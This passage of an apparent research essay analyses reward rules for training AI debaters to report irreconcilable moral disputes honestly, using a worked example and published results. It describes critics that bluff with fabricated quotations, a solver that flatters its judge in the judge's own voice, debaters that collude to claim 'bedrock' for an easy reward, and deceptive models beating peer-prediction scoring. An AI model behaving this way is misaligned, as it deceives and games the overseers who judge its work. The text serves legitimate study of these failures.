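Adjusting the fee doesn't solve the problem. A debater that has found nothing will do better by inventing a crux if the fee is lower than *a*, while a high fee makes it better not to search.

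Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested a similar trade-off when they trained a small language model on factual questions. The model earned 1 for a correct answer and lost 1 for a wrong one, and they varied the payment for "I don't know":

| Payment for "I don't know" | Correct answers | Wrong answers | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
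| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for "I don't know" from −0.5 to 0 mostly removed wrong answers. Raising it again to 0.5 reduced correct answers by 6.1 percentage points and wrong ones by only 3.6, so the model was mostly giving up on questions it could have answered. When "I don't know" earned the same reward as a wrong answer, the model almost stopped saying it.

A bedrock report differs from "I don't know" because it makes a claim about Ana and Ben, which may be false, rather than describing the model's own knowledge. A debater whose search has failed can usually support only the claim that it found no crux. A rule could let it report that for little or no reward, and reserve the larger reward for a debater that can support the stronger claim that the difference is bedrock.

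### Adding a challenger

Irving and colleagues wanted a debater to get credit for admitting ignorance only if it could defend the admission. One way to apply this to bedrock reports is to have a second model, the challenger, look for a crux after the debater reports that there is none. If the challenger finds one, the debater loses the 0.5 reward for its report and receives a penalty of 1.

Suppose the challenger is as likely to find a crux as the debater was, and a failed search again pays nothing:

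- Search for a crux: p − 0.1
- Report a bedrock difference: 0.5(1 − p) − p = 0.5 − 1.5p

Searching has the higher expected reward if p − 0.1 > 0.5 − 1.5p. This simplifies to 2.5p > 0.6, or p > 0.24, compared with p > 0.6 for the flat fee. Losing the fee would by itself lower the threshold to 0.4, and the penalty lowers it further to 0.24.

If the debater may file its report after a failed search, the threshold depends on how often the debater and the challenger find the same cruxes. It is about 0.14 if the debater's failure doesn't change the challenger's chance of success. It is only 0.05 if the two models always find the same cruxes, because the challenger then can't find one after the debater has searched and failed. A copy of the debater is therefore a good check on whether the debater searched, but it can't catch a crux that both of them miss.

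The challenger may also invent cruxes. If the judge accepts an invented crux with probability a, a true bedrock report earns 0.5 − 1.5a on average, which is negative once a is above one-third. Honest reports would then lose reward on average in the disputes where they are most useful. Penalizing the challenger for each rejected crux would help, for the same reason that a penalty for rejected cruxes helps when the rule rewards only cruxes.

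### What trained critics do

There is good evidence that a model in this role learns to invent objections. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind researchers trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, while a weaker model judged. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes that accepted its answer, and the critic's was the share that rejected it. Under one set of instructions, the critic had to put the truth first and confirm a solution if it found no material flaw. It often confirmed solutions early in training but rarely did by the end. By then it behaved like a critic instructed to find the strongest evidence against the solver, because it was rewarded only for votes against the solution.

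Telling a challenger to concede when there is no crux is therefore unlikely to work unless the challenger is rewarded for conceding. The researchers briefly tried allowing draws, but this did no better than having no critic. When they weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic mostly bluffed. It made up quotations from the solution and claimed that the solver had misread the question, which easily swayed the judge.

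Even so, the adversarial setup helped. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, and with a critic it stayed near its peak as training continued. This required limiting the critic to 150 words, because without a limit it soon won almost every time by writing at length. The problems also had definite answers, and Kenton and colleagues warn that on subjective questions a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one.

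A challenger also has to know something that the judge doesn't. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied critics that were free to agree or disagree with a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. In three of five pairings of models, the judge's score for telling right solutions from wrong ones was 7 to 16 points higher when it heard the critic as well as the solver, mainly because it accepted fewer wrong solutions. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings.

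In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of testing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and more capable models also tended to do better. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an online account that adds mathematics problems, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe the condition more simply, as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

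Nobody knows whether AI models are better than their judges at recognising bedrock disputes. A judge of code can also check an objection by working through an example, whereas a judge would have to ask Ana and Ben to check a proposed crux. Asking them once may be enough, since Elasky and colleagues found that rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

### What the debaters should argue about

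Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, treat the choice of a winner as a mathematical problem. In their example, a politician wants to know whether raising the minimum wage has usually helped or harmed productivity. Two economists with opposite views must each supply four supporting historical cases. Both can, but one has 32 to choose from and the other has 8. The politician can detect this difference by announcing an arbitrary preference, such as for countries with seven-letter names, because the economist with more cases is more likely to have some that fit.

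Heckett and Conitzer prove that rules of this kind make few mistakes when the debater who ought to win has many more arguments available than the other. If neither debater can see which arguments the other could make, the chance of a mistake can fall in proportion to the ratio between their numbers of available arguments, and no rule does better in general. It falls much faster if they can see each other's available arguments. But deciding whether any rule would always pick the right winner is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large problem.

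In this framework, the two debaters' chances of winning must add up to 1, so the judge must rule for one of them. This rule works poorly for a debate about whether the assisted dying law is right, because a report of bedrock difference favours neither Ana nor Ben. It works better if one debater claims that the dispute has a crux and the other claims that it has none, since exactly one of them is correct. The debater that claims there is no crux would still have to show that a difference in values causes the dispute, since diffuse and verbal disputes can lack cruxes too.

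That debate is also uneven, because a challenger can win with one genuine crux, while the other debater can't prove by example that none exists. The economists' story suggests a partial remedy. The judge could pick cases at random and ask both debaters to predict how Ben would decide them. A debater that understands Ben should get more of them right.

### Paying for honest reports without an answer key

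Another approach compares the reports of several debaters that study the same dispute separately. *Peer prediction* pays a reporter according to how much its report helps to predict what another reporter will say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used this method to train a language model. A third model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely the second report is, first without seeing the first report and then after seeing it. The first reporter's score is:

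score = log P(second report, given the first) − log P(second report)

Suppose 40% of disputes are bedrock, and each debater can tell whether a dispute is bedrock 80% of the time. If both are honest, each reports "bedrock" 44% of the time. But when the first debater reports "bedrock", the chance that the second will do the same rises to 64%. Measured in bits, the scores are:

| First report | Second report | Score |
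|---|---|---|
| Bedrock | Bedrock | +0.53 |
| Bedrock | Crux | −0.62 |
| Crux | Bedrock | −0.62 |
| Crux | Crux | +0.35 |

The reward favors honesty even though nobody ever finds out which disputes are really bedrock. A debater that thinks the dispute is bedrock gains 0.11 bits on average by saying so and loses 0.27 by saying the opposite. One that always reports "bedrock" without examining the dispute loses 0.11.

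Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers to questions in 85 subjects, then retrained it with peer prediction. This restored most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert was about 60 times smaller than the model and there was no answer key. But the correlation between a model's score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and only 0.02 in the humanities, which are closer to moral questions.

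In theory, no reporter gains by lying if the others are honest, so honest reporting is an equilibrium. It also earns reporters at least as much reward as any other equilibrium. The proof, like Aumann's agreement theorem, assumes that everyone shares the same prior. Qiu and colleagues also prove a weaker result for people or models with different priors, provided that the pool of reporters and experts is large and varied.

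Both results assume that each reporter has one private answer. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that reporters can usually observe other signals too. Students who grade one another's essays could save effort by grading on length or spelling, and their grades would agree better than if they had read the essays. Gao and colleagues prove that when reporters share easy signals like these, no rule based only on the reports can guarantee that honest, careful work earns the highest reward.

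Suppose both debaters report "bedrock" whenever an argument sounds angry, and half of all arguments do. Once the expert has learned this pattern, the first report predicts the second perfectly, and each debater earns a full bit per dispute, compared with an average of 0.09 bits for the honest debaters in the earlier example.

The debaters might already share the bias, so they wouldn't have to plan this. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models have more closely correlated errors. If AI models have all learned from human writing that moral disputes come down to values, peer prediction will reward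 them for repeating that claim.

Gao and colleagues recommend spot checks instead. A trusted evaluator examines a random sample of the items, and reporters earn a reward for agreeing with the evaluator on those items and a fixed payment for the rest. The researchers prove that this method needs fewer checks than combining peer prediction with a trusted evaluator, under a condition met by every suitable peer prediction method they knew of.

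In the example where 40% of disputes are bedrock disputes, a debater that always reported "crux" would be right 60% of the time, and one that searched would be right 80% of the time. If a correct report earned 5 when the evaluator checked it, and searching reduced the reward by 0.1, the debater would earn more on average by searching as long as the evaluator checked more than one dispute in ten.

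For moral disputes, a panel that interviewed the parties at length could check a report of bedrock difference, though it would make some errors. Trainers could also fix the beliefs and values of simulated people and then write disputes between them, as in the two versions of Ana and Ben. They would then know which disputes were bedrock without having to know whether assisted dying was right. But a debater might learn to recognise the tidy values of simulated people and do worse with real people.

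### Agreeing to give up

Suppose one debater argues for Ana and another for Ben, and each receives a fixed reward of 0.5 if they agree that the dispute is bedrock. Each can then get the reward with a single sentence, and they don't need to communicate to arrive at this strategy. Training will favour the strategy if it reliably brings more reward than arguing.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports a comparable result in a related form of debate, where one model argues for a claim and another estimates how likely it is to be true. The rewards should in theory have encouraged honest play, but the models learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimates or settled into strategies that conveyed no information. Peer prediction has a similar weakness. When Qiu and colleagues gave four models a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored worse than honest ones while they were a minority,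 but better once they made up half the group. The scoring was more resistant to this with a much smaller expert, and the researchers regard collusion as an unsolved problem.

Giving the challenger exactly what the debater loses would remove most of the benefit the two get from going easy on each other. The debater loses 1.5 when a challenge succeeds, counting the fee and the penalty, so the challenger would receive 1.5. The pair's combined reward would then be the same whether or not the challenge succeeded, and going easy would gain them only the 0.1 saved by not searching. A challenger acting for itself would look for a crux whenever its chance of success was above about 7%. But such a large reward also makes it more tempting to invent a crux, so this remedy depends on a judge who can detect invented ones.

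### Judges who like the answer

The explanation "they have different values" may appeal to a judge even when it is false, because it blames neither party and lets the judge avoid deciding who is right. No study seems to have tested whether judges accept this explanation too readily.

In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a solver with no critic learned to suit the judge by adding comments in the judge's voice to its solutions. It did so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training, and nearly always by 60%. If judges are too easily swayed by talk of different values, debaters are likely to learn to exploit this in the same way.

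Trainers could measure the weakness before using a judge by showing the judge bedrock reports about disputes that they knew had a crux, and comparing how often it accepted these with how often it accepted invented cruxes. Hiding the report's general statement about values might also help, because the judge would then see only specific claims that Ana and Ben could confirm or deny.

### Paying for what a report contains

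The last rule gives no reward for merely stating that a dispute is bedrock. The reward depends on the details in the report and on the tests it has passed.

Some of the tests can be predictions. The challenger names a fact, such as pressure on patients being rare, and the debater gives the probability that Ben would still oppose the law. Ben then answers for himself. The trainer can penalize the debater by the square of its error. If the debater gives 90% and Ben still opposes the law, the penalty is 0.01, but if he switches sides, it is 0.81. A debater that always gives 50% gets a penalty of 0.25 every time. On average, a debater gets the lowest penalty by giving the probability it believes.

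A debater that understood Ben would predict that he would switch in version 1, which would reveal the crux, and that he would stay where he was in version 2. Ben's answer settles the matter in both cases, so the debater has nothing to gain by persuading the judge. Another result from Kenton and colleagues favours this design. When they trained critics using an answer key, critics rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do it reasonably well, but those that had to convince the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly.

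Suppose a report earns 0.6 if it passes all its tests, and a report on a true bedrock dispute passes 90% of the time after a careful search but 20% of the time without one. Searching and then reporting earns (0.9 × 0.6) − 0.1 = 0.44, while reporting at once earns 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The table compares the four rules in version 2, assuming that the judge accepts 30% of invented cruxes and that debaters may report after a failed search.

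| Rule | Invent a crux | Report bedrock at once | Search, then report bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only for cruxes | 0.30 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Flat fee | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Flat fee, with a challenger that invents cruxes | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Fee for a tested report | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.44 |

An honest challenger would find nothing in version 2, so the payments would be the same as under the flat fee. Searching first is the best choice only under the rule that tests the report. But that result depends on the pass rates. If a debater could pass 80% of the time without searching, it would earn 0.48 and have no reason to search.

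The tests can also fail because of the people who take part in them. Ben may predict his own reactions badly, and he may have a crux that the challenger never thinks to ask about. Interviewing people like Ben takes time, so trainers could probably do it for only a small share of disputes, much as Gao and colleagues propose for trusted evaluators.

A list of disputes in which early debaters found no crux would also need updating, because later debaters could find one as they got better at searching. Wei and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they gave their model extra credit for saying "I don't know" to questions that it had got wrong 256 times out of 256 before training. This made the model slightly less truthful overall, which they attribute to the labels staying the same while the model's knowledge changed.

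No one appears to have published a system trained to report bedrock differences under any of these rules. CruxBench, from Dai and colleagues, measures how well models find cruxes but doesn't train them to do it. Its AI checker agreed with human checkers 92.6% of the time about whether and when a crux had been answered, which suggests that part of the process could be automated. But those cruxes concerned events in the news, and the checker didn't have to establish whether anyone's moral view depended on them.
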